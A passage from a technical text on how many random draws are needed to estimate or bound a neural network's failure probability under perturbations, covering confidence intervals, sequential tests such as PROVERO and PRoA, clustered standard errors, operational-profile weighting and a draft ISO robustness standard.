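Suppose the tester wants an estimate within one percentage point of the true p. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a larger error for independent results between 0 and 1:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted error probability δ and solving for N gives

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

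With a margin ε of 0.01 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the number of draws is ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445. Halving the margin quadruples this number, but raising the confidence to 99% increases it by less than half.

The inequality holds for every p, so N has to be large enough for the hardest case, p = 0.5, where the variance peaks. A tester who already knows that p is small can manage with fewer draws. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a bound by Massart for this purpose. They had good reason to economise, because each of their samples is a whole network with randomly drawn weights, which a formal verifier then has to check. If an interval with confidence 1 − α puts p at no more than b, and b is below one half, the requirement becomes

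$$N>\frac{2}{9\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{2}{\delta-\alpha}\Big)\,(3b+\varepsilon)\big(3(1-b)-\varepsilon\big).$$

For b = 0.02, α = 0.01 and the same margin and overall confidence as before, 1,784 draws suffice. Cardelli and colleagues update the interval after every draw. A tester can instead compute the interval from a pilot sample and then draw a fresh sample of the calculated size. This avoids the problem with repeated checks described below.

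### Estimating p within a percentage of itself

A margin of one percentage point is useless when p is 0.0001, because an estimate of zero would satisfy it. The tester then needs a margin relative to p, such as 10%. An estimate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true value in about 95% of tests, provided that the expected number of failures is large. For a relative margin r this gives

$$N\approx\frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{r^2\,p}.$$

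For r = 0.1 and p = 0.0001, N is about 3.84 million. The million draws calculated earlier make the standard error 10% of p, so only about two thirds of estimates fall within 10% of p. The Chernoff bound gives a guarantee that doesn't rely on the normal approximation, but it requires 3 ln(2/δ)/(r²p) draws, or about 11 million.

All these formulas contain the unknown p. One solution is to keep drawing until a fixed number of failures, k, has occurred, instead of fixing the number of draws. If this takes N draws, the estimate of p is (k − 1)/(N − 1), which is correct on average. With k = 400, the relative standard error is about 5%, whatever the value of p. If p is extremely small, however, the test may take too long to be practical.

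### Showing that p lies below a threshold

Often the tester only needs to show that p is below an acceptable limit θ. The test that requires the fewest samples accepts the model if N draws produce no failures.

Suppose that p is θ or more. Each draw then passes with probability at most 1 − θ, so all N pass with probability at most (1 − θ)^N. The tester chooses N so that this is no more than δ:

$$(1-\theta)^N\le\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad N\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\theta)}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\theta}.$$

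With δ = 0.05, N is 2,995 for θ = 0.001 and 2,995,731 for θ = 0.000001. At this 95% confidence level, ln(1/δ) is about 3, which gives the *rule of three*, that N samples with no failures support a failure probability below 3/N.

The 95% means that a model whose failure probability is at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this model is below the limit.

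The test needs few draws, but it rejects many good models. A model with p = 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 draws without a failure, and a model with p = 0.0001 has only a 74% chance. The tester can reject fewer good models by allowing some failures and drawing more samples. For the same limit and confidence, a plan that allows up to three failures needs 7,752 draws. It accepts the model with p = 0.0001 about 99% of the time and the one with p = 0.0005 about 46% of the time.

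### Sample sizes compared

In this table, the first column is the true p for the estimation aims and the limit θ for the last aim.

| p or θ | Within ±0.01, 95% (Hoeffding) | Relative standard error of 10% | Within ±10% of p, 95% | Below θ, 95%, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18,445 | 900 | 3,460 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 9,900 | 38,000 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 18,445 | 99,900 | 384,000 | 2,995 |
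| 0.0001 | 18,445 | 1 million | 3.84 million | 29,956 |
| 0.000001 | 18,445 | 100 million | 384 million | 3 million |

In every row, estimating a small p to within 10% takes more than 100 times as many draws as showing that p is below the same value. Baluta and colleagues report an average of 0.003 seconds per draw for large image networks on a graphics card. At that speed, 2,995 draws take nine seconds, three million take two and a half hours, and 384 million take 13 days. Multilevel splitting can estimate very small probabilities with far fewer runs of the model.

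These formulas don't depend on the number of values in the input. Each draw contributes only a pass or a failure, so 2,995 draws without a failure support the same conclusion for an input with three values as for a photograph with 150,528. The size of a systematic search does depend on the number of values. A grid with only two settings for each colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph would have 2^3072 points. In random sampling, the number of values can still affect p and the compute needed to run the model.

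### Intervals after few or no failures

The tester should report an interval along with the estimate. The textbook method, the *normal approximation*, takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using the estimate in place of p in the standard error formula. This method is unreliable when the estimate is near zero. After 0 failures in 1,000 draws, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model never fails. After 3 failures, the interval runs from −0.04% to 0.64%, although a probability can't be negative.

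The method also misses the true value too often. If p is 0.001, a test of 1,000 draws finds no failures 37% of the time and then gives an interval from 0% to 0%. As a result, the 95% interval contains p in only about 63% of tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for small evaluations of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) The paper found that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also performed poorly, and that better-suited frequentist and Bayesian intervals were much more reliable.

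The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the binomial distribution directly. It contains every value of p that would make the observed count reasonably likely. For k failures in N draws, its limits satisfy

$$\Pr(K\ge k\mid p_{\text{low}})=\frac{\delta}{2},\qquad \Pr(K\le k\mid p_{\text{high}})=\frac{\delta}{2}.$$

When k is 0, the lower limit is 0 and the second equation becomes (1 − p_high)^N = δ/2. For 1,000 draws and 95% confidence, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/1000), or 0.368%. The rule of three gives 0.3% because the whole 5% chance of error is on one side. This one-sided limit is an *upper confidence bound*, which lies above the true p in at least 95% of repeated tests. It is the natural choice when only a high failure probability would be a problem.

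For other counts, software can compute the limits from the *Beta distribution*, a family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. The lower limit is the δ/2 quantile of Beta(k, N − k + 1), and the upper limit is the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, N − k). The probability that the interval contains the true p is at least 1 − δ and often higher, so the interval can be wider than necessary.

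A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes what the tester believes about p before the test. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the distribution after k failures in N draws is Beta(a + k, b + N − k), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Two common priors are the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0 and 1.

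| 95% interval | 0 failures in 1,000 | 3 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.04% to 0.64% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 0.368% | 0.062% to 0.874% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.003% to 0.368% | 0.109% to 0.873% |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 0.000% to 0.251% | 0.085% to 0.798% |

Only someone who accepts the prior can say that p lies inside the Bayesian interval with 95% probability. With no failures, the Jeffreys prior lowers the upper limit by about a third. A more confident prior can replace the test altogether. Starting from Beta(1, 1000) has the same effect as starting from the uniform prior and adding 999 imaginary draws with no failures. For a safety claim, the Clopper–Pearson interval or the uniform prior is therefore easier to defend.

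### Why stopping on a good result breaks the interval

Fixing N in advance can waste samples. If the model fails on 30 of the first 100 draws of a zero-failure test, the remaining 2,895 draws are unnecessary. Stopping at that point can't cause the tester to accept a bad model, but extending the test after a disappointing result can.

Suppose a tester plans 2,995 draws, allowing no failures, and sees one. A test of 4,742 draws that allowed one failure would also have had 95% confidence, so the tester extends the test to that length. After a second failure the tester extends it to 6,294 draws, allowing two failures, and after a third to 7,752, allowing three. Each plan alone would accept a model with p = 0.001 at most 5% of the time, but a tester who extends the test in this way accepts it about 11% of the time, because the model has four chances to pass. With no limit on the number of extensions,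 the model would eventually pass.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, describe the same problem in online product experiments, where companies watch the results continuously but use intervals designed for a fixed sample. Their remedy is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each draw, that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(p\in[L_n,U_n]\ \text{for every } n\ge1\big)\ge1-\delta .$$

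An ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage probability at a single n fixed in advance. A confidence sequence covers the true failure rate at all n simultaneously with the stated probability, so the tester may stop at any time and for any reason, but its intervals are wider. One sequence constructed by Howard and colleagues stays less than twice as wide as the fixed-sample normal interval while the sample size grows by five orders of magnitude. Since width shrinks with the square root of n, an interval twice as wide needs about four times as many draws to reach the same width.

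A simpler remedy is to decide on the number of checks in advance and divide δ among them. This works because the chance that at least one interval misses p is at most the sum of the individual chances (the *union bound*). With ten planned checks and an overall δ of 5%, each check gets 0.5%, and a clean run needs 5,296 draws instead of 2,995 to support p below 0.001. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) applies the same idea to Hoeffding's inequality, with a check after every draw for up to T draws. In the one-sided formula, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(T/δ). When T is one million, this widens a 95% margin by a factor of about 2.4.

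### PROVERO

PROVERO, a sampling tool by Baluta and colleagues, takes a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. If the failure rate p is at most θ, the tool returns "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ, and if p is above θ + η, it returns "No" with at least that probability. Between these two values, neither answer is guaranteed.

The basic component is a test with a fixed sample size that distinguishes p ≤ θ₁ from p > θ₂. It draws

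$$N=\frac{\big(\sqrt{3\theta_1}+\sqrt{2\theta_2}\big)^2}{(\theta_2-\theta_1)^2}\,\ln\frac1\delta$$

samples and compares the observed failure rate with a cut-off between θ₁ and θ₂. The formula comes from Chernoff bounds, and the cut-off makes both kinds of error sufficiently unlikely. The squared gap in the denominator makes the test cheap when θ₁ and θ₂ are far apart and very expensive when they are close.

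PROVERO therefore tries the cheap tests first:

1. Test an interval below the threshold, starting with 0 to θ. If the result shows that p is at or below the interval's lower end, return "Yes".
2. Test an interval above the threshold, starting with θ + η to 1. If the result shows that p is above the interval's upper end, return "No".
3. Halve both intervals by moving their outer ends towards the threshold, and repeat.
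4. When both intervals have shrunk to the width η, run one last test between θ and θ + η.

With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first test above the threshold takes fewer than 40 draws and the last possible test takes more than seven million. If a model's p is far from the threshold, PROVERO stops before the largest tests. Baluta and colleagues calculate that it needs 4,246 draws to return "No" if p is 0.3. Estimating p to the required accuracy with a direct Chernoff bound would take more than 55 million draws.

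PROVERO checks the data many times, but its parameters determine the list of intervals and the sample size for each before the first draw. If there can be at most n tests, each gets an error probability of δ/n. PROVERO can give a wrong answer only if one of these tests does, so by the union bound its overall error probability is at most δ.

Baluta and colleagues ran the tool on 33 networks for handwritten digits and five large ImageNet networks, with δ = 0.01 throughout:

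| Networks | θ and η | Average draws per image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.0001 and 0.001 | 80,424 | 29.78 seconds per image, on average for the group |
| VGG16, VGG19, Inception-v3 | 0.001 and 0.001 | about 645,000 to 664,000 | 0.003 seconds per draw |
| PixelDP, a network with built-in randomness | 0.01 and 0.01 | 20,753 | about 1,500 seconds per image |

For the three ImageNet networks, the paper also gives a second set of average draw counts, from about 723,000 to 745,000. At 0.003 seconds per draw, both sets amount to more than half an hour per image. PixelDP is slow despite its few draws because it runs 25 internal samples for every prediction. Compared with direct estimation, PROVERO used 687 times fewer draws on the digit networks at the settings in the table and 74 times fewer on the ImageNet networks. It returned no decision for fewer than 5% of the digit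 cases and fewer than 2% of the ImageNet cases.

With a threshold of θ = 0.0001 and a tolerance of η = 0.001, a "Yes" from PROVERO supports only p ≤ 0.0011, 11 times the nominal threshold. A zero-failure test supports the same limit at 99% confidence with 4,185 draws, about a nineteenth as many as PROVERO uses on average, but it would reject more of the models that qualify.

### A single test with three answers

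The tool by Li and colleagues replaces the list of intervals with one running test. It computes a confidence interval after every draw, returns "Yes" once the upper limit is at or below θ, and returns "No" once the lower limit is above θ + η. If neither happens within a preset maximum number of draws, it returns "None". A "Yes" here supports p ≤ θ without the tolerance η.

The researchers implemented the intervals in two ways, with a confidence sequence and with Clopper–Pearson intervals that divide δ equally among all the checks. With θ = 1%, η = 0.5% and δ = 1%, the maximum is 22,105 draws. Each Clopper–Pearson check then has an error probability of less than one in two million, and a network that never fails passes after 1,523 draws, compared with 459 for a zero-failure test with a single check.

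Li and colleagues compared their tool with PROVERO in searches for the largest radius at which p stays below 1%. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, PROVERO averaged 348,700 draws per search, against 96,000 for their tool with the shared Clopper–Pearson intervals and 82,600 with the confidence sequence. Across four settings, PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws as their tool. Part of this advantage comes from their tool's option to answer "None". When they forced a confidence-sequence version to choose between "Yes" and "No", as PROVERO does, the ratio fell to 2.30–2.41.

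They also checked the error rates on simulated data with known values of p, running 1,000 tests at each of 12 values. The tool never returned "Yes" in the 5,000 tests with p above θ + η, or "No" in the 5,000 with p below θ. Every test reached a decision when p was at most half of θ or at least twice θ + η. Close to the threshold, the tool returned "None" in 88% to 100% of tests.

A search over radii is another form of repeated checking. The maximum number of radii that Li and colleagues could test in one search ranged from 22 to 32. Each test had 99% confidence, which guarantees only 68% to 78% confidence for the whole search. Dividing δ among the radii restored 99% confidence. This took about 1.5 times as many draws and changed the resulting radius by less than 1%. Anyone who tests several radii and reports the best one should make this correction.

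### Adaptive Hoeffding bounds in PRoA

PRoA, the method by Zhang et al. for rotations, blur and similar transformations, keeps sampling until its estimate is clearly on one side of a tolerated failure probability τ. It uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality that holds at any stopping time, with the margin

$$\varepsilon(n)=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1}n+1)+\tfrac{1}{1.8}\ln(24/\delta)}{n}} .$$

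After n draws, PRoA certifies the input if p̂ + ε(n) ≤ τ and rejects it if p̂ − ε(n) > τ. Otherwise it draws again. The first term under the root keeps the bound valid whenever sampling stops, and it grows extremely slowly with n. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) had already used this bound, which comes from a 2016 paper by Shengjia Zhao and three co-authors. According to the survey by Zhao, ProTIP, the method for text-to-image models, also uses an adaptive Hoeffding inequality.

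At 95% confidence, the adaptive margin after 10,000 draws is 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the fixed-sample inequality. Reaching a margin of one point takes about 63,000 draws instead of 18,445.

Zhang et al. tested four ImageNet networks with τ = 5% and a δ of one in ten billion. For rotation, blur, and combined changes in brightness and contrast, PRoA averaged 2,420 to 9,950 draws and about 4 to 71 seconds per image. It was usually slower than the two fixed-size methods but often certified more images. Blur was an exception on speed, with a ResNet taking 6.66 seconds per image with PRoA and 14.16 and 10.43 seconds with the other methods. Only 17% of images passed, and a failure rate far above 5% can be detected after few draws.

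PRoA counts a draw as a failure if any class probability moves by at least half the gap between the two highest probabilities for the original image. Every change of label meets this condition, but some changes that leave the label the same also meet it, so PRoA can overestimate p.

The bound is a poor choice for small thresholds because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the low variance of rare failures. Even if no draw fails, PRoA's formula needs about 6.5 million draws to certify p below 0.001 at 95% confidence, while the zero-failure rule needs 2,995. Clopper–Pearson intervals with a shared δ, or a confidence sequence designed for counts of failures, also allow early stopping but need far fewer draws.

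### What zero failures leave open

If a model's failure probability is one in a million, the chance that 700,000 draws produce no failures is (1 − 0.000001)^700,000, or 49.7%. That chance is less than 0.1% if the failure probability is one in 100,000, and 93% if it is one in ten million.

After 700,000 draws with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 4.3 in a million. A tester should report this bound rather than a failure rate of 0%. At that rate, the camera in the earlier example, which takes 30 pictures a second, would fail about 11 times a day.

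Plain Monte Carlo missed eight violations in Webb and colleagues' collision network, finding no failures in ten billion samples for each. Even that many samples without a failure support only the conclusion that the failure probability is below about three in ten billion.

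## From one input to a test set and to use

A failure probability is defined for a single input. To describe a model, the tester estimates this probability for many inputs and combines the results. The method of combining them can change which of two models looks more robust.

### Four summaries that can disagree

Let p₁ to p_m be the failure probabilities of m inputs. A tester can summarise them in four ways:

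| Summary | Definition |
|---|---|
| Mean probabilistic robustness | One minus the average of the p_i |
| Share within tolerance | The share of inputs with p_i no higher than a chosen limit τ |
| Conditional value-at-risk | The average p_i over a chosen share of inputs, those with the highest p_i |
| At-least-one-failure rate | The share of inputs on which one or more of N sampled attempts fail, on average $\frac1m\sum_i\big[1-(1-p_i)^N\big]$ |

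Here are the results for two invented models on five inputs, with a tolerance of 1%, a tail of the worst 20% (one input) and N = 20:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| p for the five inputs | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0.5%, 40% | 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% |
| Mean probabilistic robustness | 91.9% | **96.0%** |
| Share within tolerance | **80%** | 0% |
| Conditional value-at-risk | 40% | **6%** |
| At-least-one-failure rate | **21.9%** | 54.0% |

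Model B does better on the mean and the tail, and model A does better on the other two summaries, but those last two results depend on the settings. With a tolerance of 10%, all of B's inputs qualify, so B does better on that summary too. With N = 1, the at-least-one-failure rate equals the mean failure probability, which is lower for B.

The mean failure rate across inputs suits a company that pays the same amount for every failure. If each input is a different patient, the tail of the distribution shows how often the model fails for the patients with the highest failure rates. The at-least-one-failure rate fits cases where someone can keep trying until the model fails.

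*PRBench* (Zhang and colleagues) reports the first two summaries. It takes the second from *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022), which proposed training models to withstand most perturbations instead of all. Robey and colleagues apply conditional value-at-risk within a single input, averaging the loss over the most harmful perturbations. This needs a graded loss, because with pass-or-fail results the average over the worst 10% of draws is ten times p, capped at 1.

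The *PRBench* results show that failures can be spread unevenly across images. The ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had a mean probabilistic robustness of 97.64% under uniform noise of radius 0.03, but its estimated failure probability was above 1% for 10% of the images and above 10% for 5% of them.

The mean and the share of images within tolerance can rank real networks differently too. Zhang and colleagues trained the same design with two methods that use gradient attacks, PGD and TRADES. The PGD network had the better mean (99.63% against 99.55%), but the TRADES network had a larger share of images within a tolerance of 1% (98.22% against 98.01%). The second gap is about as large as its standard error, so it may be chance. It also depends on the denominator, because each figure covers only the images that the given network classifies correctly without noise. Of all test images, 82.2% were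 both correct and within tolerance for PGD and 81.9% for TRADES, which puts PGD ahead.

### More inputs or more perturbations

Suppose the tester draws m inputs at random from a population and n perturbations for each. The observed failure share of an input varies for two reasons. The input may be easy or hard, so p_i itself has a variance across inputs. Given the input, the n draws add binomial variance, p_i(1 − p_i)/n. The law of total variance says that the two parts add up:

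$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_i)=\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{n}.$$

Averaging over m independent inputs divides this by m. Writing σ_B² for the between-input variance, Var(p_i), and σ_W² for the mean within-input variance, E[p_i(1 − p_i)], gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_B^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{mn},$$

where μ̂ is the estimated mean failure probability. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same split for language models that answer each question several times. Extra perturbations shrink only the second term, so however large n is, the standard error cannot fall below σ_B/√m.

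In this example, the budget is 10,000 model calls and the failure probabilities follow a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution, which has a mean of 0.1. About 62% of inputs fail on at most 1% of draws, while a few fail on nearly all. The between-input and within-input variances are both 0.1 × 0.9/2, or 0.045.

| Inputs | Perturbations per input | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.067 |
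| 100 | 100 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.003 |

If a tester runs 100 inputs with 100 perturbations each and wrongly treats all 10,000 calls as independent, the single-input formula gives a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/10,000), or 0.003. The true standard error is seven times as large.

The distribution in the example has empirical support. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that a Beta(a, 1 − a) distribution, with a equal to the model's mean accuracy, fits the accuracies of language models on individual questions well. But Wang's data reflect the randomness of the models' own answers, so anyone testing with perturbations should check the spread in a pilot sample.

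The tester can estimate the standard error without knowing either variance by computing the failure share for each input, taking the standard deviation of those m shares and dividing by √m. As with a single input, this doesn't work when there are no failures. The rule of three still works, but it must be applied to the number of inputs, not the number of calls. A run of 100 inputs with 100 perturbations each and no failures supports a mean failure probability below about 3%, not 0.03%, because in the worst case 3% of inputs always fail and the sample happened to contain none of them.

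This analysis applies to claims about the population the inputs came from. If the claim covers only the inputs in the test, the between-input term disappears, and the standard error for 100 inputs with 100 perturbations each is 0.002. Wang's example of this case is a driving theory test whose questions are public.

A single perturbation per input is the best use of a budget only when inputs are free. If a new labelled input costs as much as c model calls, the variance for a given budget is smallest at

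$$n=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_B^2}} .$$

With equal variances and c = 100, this gives ten perturbations per input. When the number of inputs is fixed, Miller advises raising n until σ_W²/n is far below σ_B², because further draws then change little.

### Summaries that need many draws per input

A small n is enough to estimate the mean because the mean is linear in the failure probabilities, so the errors of individual inputs cancel. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) show in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* that when a summary applies a non-linear function to each estimate, the result is generally biased, and both the number of inputs and the number of draws per input have to grow to remove the error.

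The share of inputs within tolerance is non-linear in this way. In the Beta example, 62.1% of inputs have a true p no higher than 1%. With ten draws per input, an input appears to meet the tolerance only if none of the ten fail, which happens for 74.0% of inputs on average. Testing a million inputs with ten draws each would still give 74%. The figure falls to 64.9% with 100 draws per input and to 62.4% with 1,000.

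Conditional value-at-risk has the opposite bias, because the inputs with the highest estimates include some with unlucky draws. Suppose every input has a failure probability of exactly 5% and the tester makes ten draws for each. The worst tenth of a large test set then has an average observed failure rate of about 20%. A tester can avoid this exaggeration by selecting the worst inputs with one set of draws and estimating their failure rate with a fresh set. The second estimate tends to be a little low, because the selection misses some of the truly worst inputs.

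Any claim about a specific input, such as one road sign, also requires many draws. Estimating the at-least-one-failure rate requires at least N draws per input unless the tester assumes a distribution for the failure probabilities.

### Clustered standard errors

Results that share an input form a *cluster*, a group of observations that tend to go up or down together. Inputs can form larger clusters as well, such as frames from one video or questions about one passage. The clustered standard error allows for this. With M results y_i in total and mean ȳ, it is

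$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1M\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters } c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(y_i-\bar y)\Big)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster, then squares the sum. If the deviations are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they all have the same sign, they add up instead, and the whole cluster counts as little more than one observation.

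Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on real evaluations, and the ratio between them varied enough that a tester has to calculate it for each test set. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 clusters, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

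The bootstrap needs the same care. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a test with several paraphrases of each question and resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. It also cites Solomon Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

Reusing one set of noise patterns on every image creates another kind of cluster. An unusually harmful pattern then affects all the images, and adding more images doesn't average out its effect. Drawing fresh noise for each image avoids this.

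### Comparing two models on the same perturbations

When the aim is to compare two models, the tester should give both the same inputs and, for each input, the same perturbations. The variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B),$$

and the covariance is usually positive, because inputs and perturbations that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

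Suppose models A and B are tested on the same 1,000 images, each perturbed once. Both models fail on 40 images, A alone fails on another 30, and B alone fails on another 10, so the failure rate is 7% for A and 5% for B. If we treat the results as two separate samples, the difference of two percentage points has a standard error of 1.06 points and could be due to chance. If we use the difference between the models on each image, the standard error falls to 0.63 points, and the two-point difference is more than three standard errors.

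HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. Wang calculated that with separate samples and one answer per problem, two models' scores on it must differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different at the 5% level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. The software library *evalci* (2026) performs paired and clustered comparisons.

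Two models' averages can't be paired if each covers only the inputs that its own model gets right, as in *PRBench*, because the averages then cover different inputs. The tester can limit the comparison to inputs that both models get right, or include every input and count an error on the unaltered input as a failure.

### Many claims at once

Testing many inputs also makes at least one false claim more likely. Suppose a tester runs the zero-failure test from the previous section on 1,000 inputs, with 2,995 draws each, to show that p is below 0.001 for each input. If p were exactly 0.001 for every input, about 50 would still pass by chance.

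For 95% confidence that no input passes wrongly, the union bound gives each test an error probability of 0.05/1,000. This raises the number of draws per input to 9,899, a little more than three times as many. If a few errors are acceptable, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less demanding. It limits the expected share of claims that are false, provided the tests are independent.

Researchers who compare many models face the same problem, since ten models already form 45 pairs.

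### Weighting inputs by how often they occur

A test set often has a different mix of inputs from the one a product will meet. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of inputs in actual use, a notion from software engineering. If an input of type i occurs with probability w_i and fails with probability p_i, the failure probability of the next input is

$$\lambda=\sum_i w_i\,p_i .$$

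Suppose a camera system fails on 0.2% of perturbed daytime images and 3% of perturbed night images. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the failure rate is 1.6%. If 95% of use is in daylight, the failure rate in use is 0.34%.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, built such an estimate for image classifiers:

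1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate each cell's weight by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every data point and adds up the bumps.
3. Estimate each cell's failure probability by random sampling.
4. Multiply the two and add up the products.

Photographs have far too many cells for this, so the researchers compressed the images to 8 or 16 numbers, divided up that smaller space and tested only the cells with the highest weights. The weighting changed the results by very different amounts:

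| Data | Cells tested | Unweighted average failure rate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 62,500 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 170,000 | 0.107 | 0.037 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 23,000 | 0.238 | 0.234 |

For the points in a square, weighting made the result worse because the classifier's errors were near the class boundary, where most of the data were.

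These estimates depend on strong assumptions. The researchers took the profile from the data set, although they note that developers usually collect balanced training data rather than data in the proportions of real use. The image results have no confidence bounds. For the points in a square, the paper gives an upper bound of 0.004899, which equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the figure in the variance column. If that figure really is a variance, the paper's formula requires its square root, and the bound should be close to 0.009.

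The profile can also guide the search for failures. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that testers who ignore the profile are likely to waste effort on failures that users will rarely encounter.

### From the model's failures to the system's

Some systems act only when called upon, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant. Engineers measure the reliability of such a system by its *probability of failure on demand*. For a system that runs continuously, they use failures per hour. If the probability of failure on demand is f and demands are independent, the chance of no failures in t demands is (1 − f)^t. With f at one in 10,000, the chance of no failures in 10,000 demands is 37%.

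In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models. They argue that a benchmark score doesn't measure reliability, because it describes a fixed data set and not future use. Their method predicts the chance of a failure-free run of future tasks, weights each kind of task by its frequency, and reports a range of probabilities for a range of prior beliefs. In a simple case with a uniform prior, even after 1,000 tasks without a failure, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures is only 50%. The method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so it does not cover agents whose earlier steps affect later ones.

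Even a correctly weighted average of local failure rates is not the failure rate of a system, partly because it may omit inputs the model gets wrong without any perturbation. The ordinary ResNet-18 in *PRBench* misclassified about 5% of unaltered images, and counting those as failures raises its failure rate under noise from 2.4% to 7.4%.

Another reason is that systems often fail only after several errors in a row. For example, suppose a car brakes unless its camera network misses a pedestrian in ten consecutive frames, and the network misses 10% of frames on average. If all misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be one in ten billion. If instead scenes differ in difficulty according to the Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution and misses are independent only within a scene, the probability is 1.3%, because the network misses some pedestrians in almost every frame. This system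 failure rate is more than 100 million times higher, although the mean failure probability per frame is the same.

According to Zhao, safety is a property of a whole system, including its backup components, fail-safes and human supervision, so no figure for the model alone can establish it. Zhao divides the missing work into three steps. Engineers must first choose a reliability measure and an acceptable level of risk for the application. They must then express the system's reliability in terms of the model's failure probabilities. This requires inputs and perturbations that follow the operational profile, a radius taken from the system's specification, and a definition of model "failure" that corresponds to something that matters to the system. Finally, they must carry the uncertainty of each estimate through to the result. Zhao considers a rigorous general method an open problem and calls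 for complete case studies.

### What the draft ISO standard requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has drafted a standard for statistical tests of neural-network robustness, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3. It is a companion to ISO's standard on formal methods, ISO (2023). In June 2026, ISO listed the draft as under development, with voting closed.

The draft that ISO (2025) circulated for comment requires developers to document the intended domain of use and to set and justify thresholds before the assessment. They must use representative data and check each part of the domain against its own threshold. They must test perturbations separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations. Once the system is in use, they must collect new data and repeat the assessment at regular intervals that depend on the risk.

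The draft describes two decision rules for tests that sample perturbations. Under the first, a system counts as robust if the *measured* percentage of failed test cases is below a threshold. The second compares the probability of a violation with a critical probability. The draft does not specify a number of samples or a confidence level, so ten draws without a failure would satisfy a threshold of 1% under the first rule. A model that fails on 5% of perturbations has a 60% chance of passing this test. To support a claim about the true failure rate, a tester has to go beyond the draft and compare the threshold with an upper confidence bound, calculated with samples clustered by input.

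## Estimating failures too rare for plain sampling

Plain Monte Carlo would need 100 trillion runs of the model to estimate a failure probability of one in a trillion with a relative error of 10%. Two families of methods need far fewer runs. *Multilevel splitting* moves a set of samples towards failure in stages. *Importance sampling* draws samples from a different distribution, under which failures are common, and corrects the result for the change in distribution.

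### Multilevel splitting step by step

Plain Monte Carlo records only whether each draw failed. Splitting also uses the score, which shows how close the output came to failure. Choose a rising series of scores, called levels, that starts at minus infinity and ends at 0, where failure begins. A perturbation that causes failure has passed every level on the way, so

$$p=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big(s\ge L_k \,\big|\, s\ge L_{k-1}\big),\qquad L_0=-\infty,\quad L_K=0 .$$

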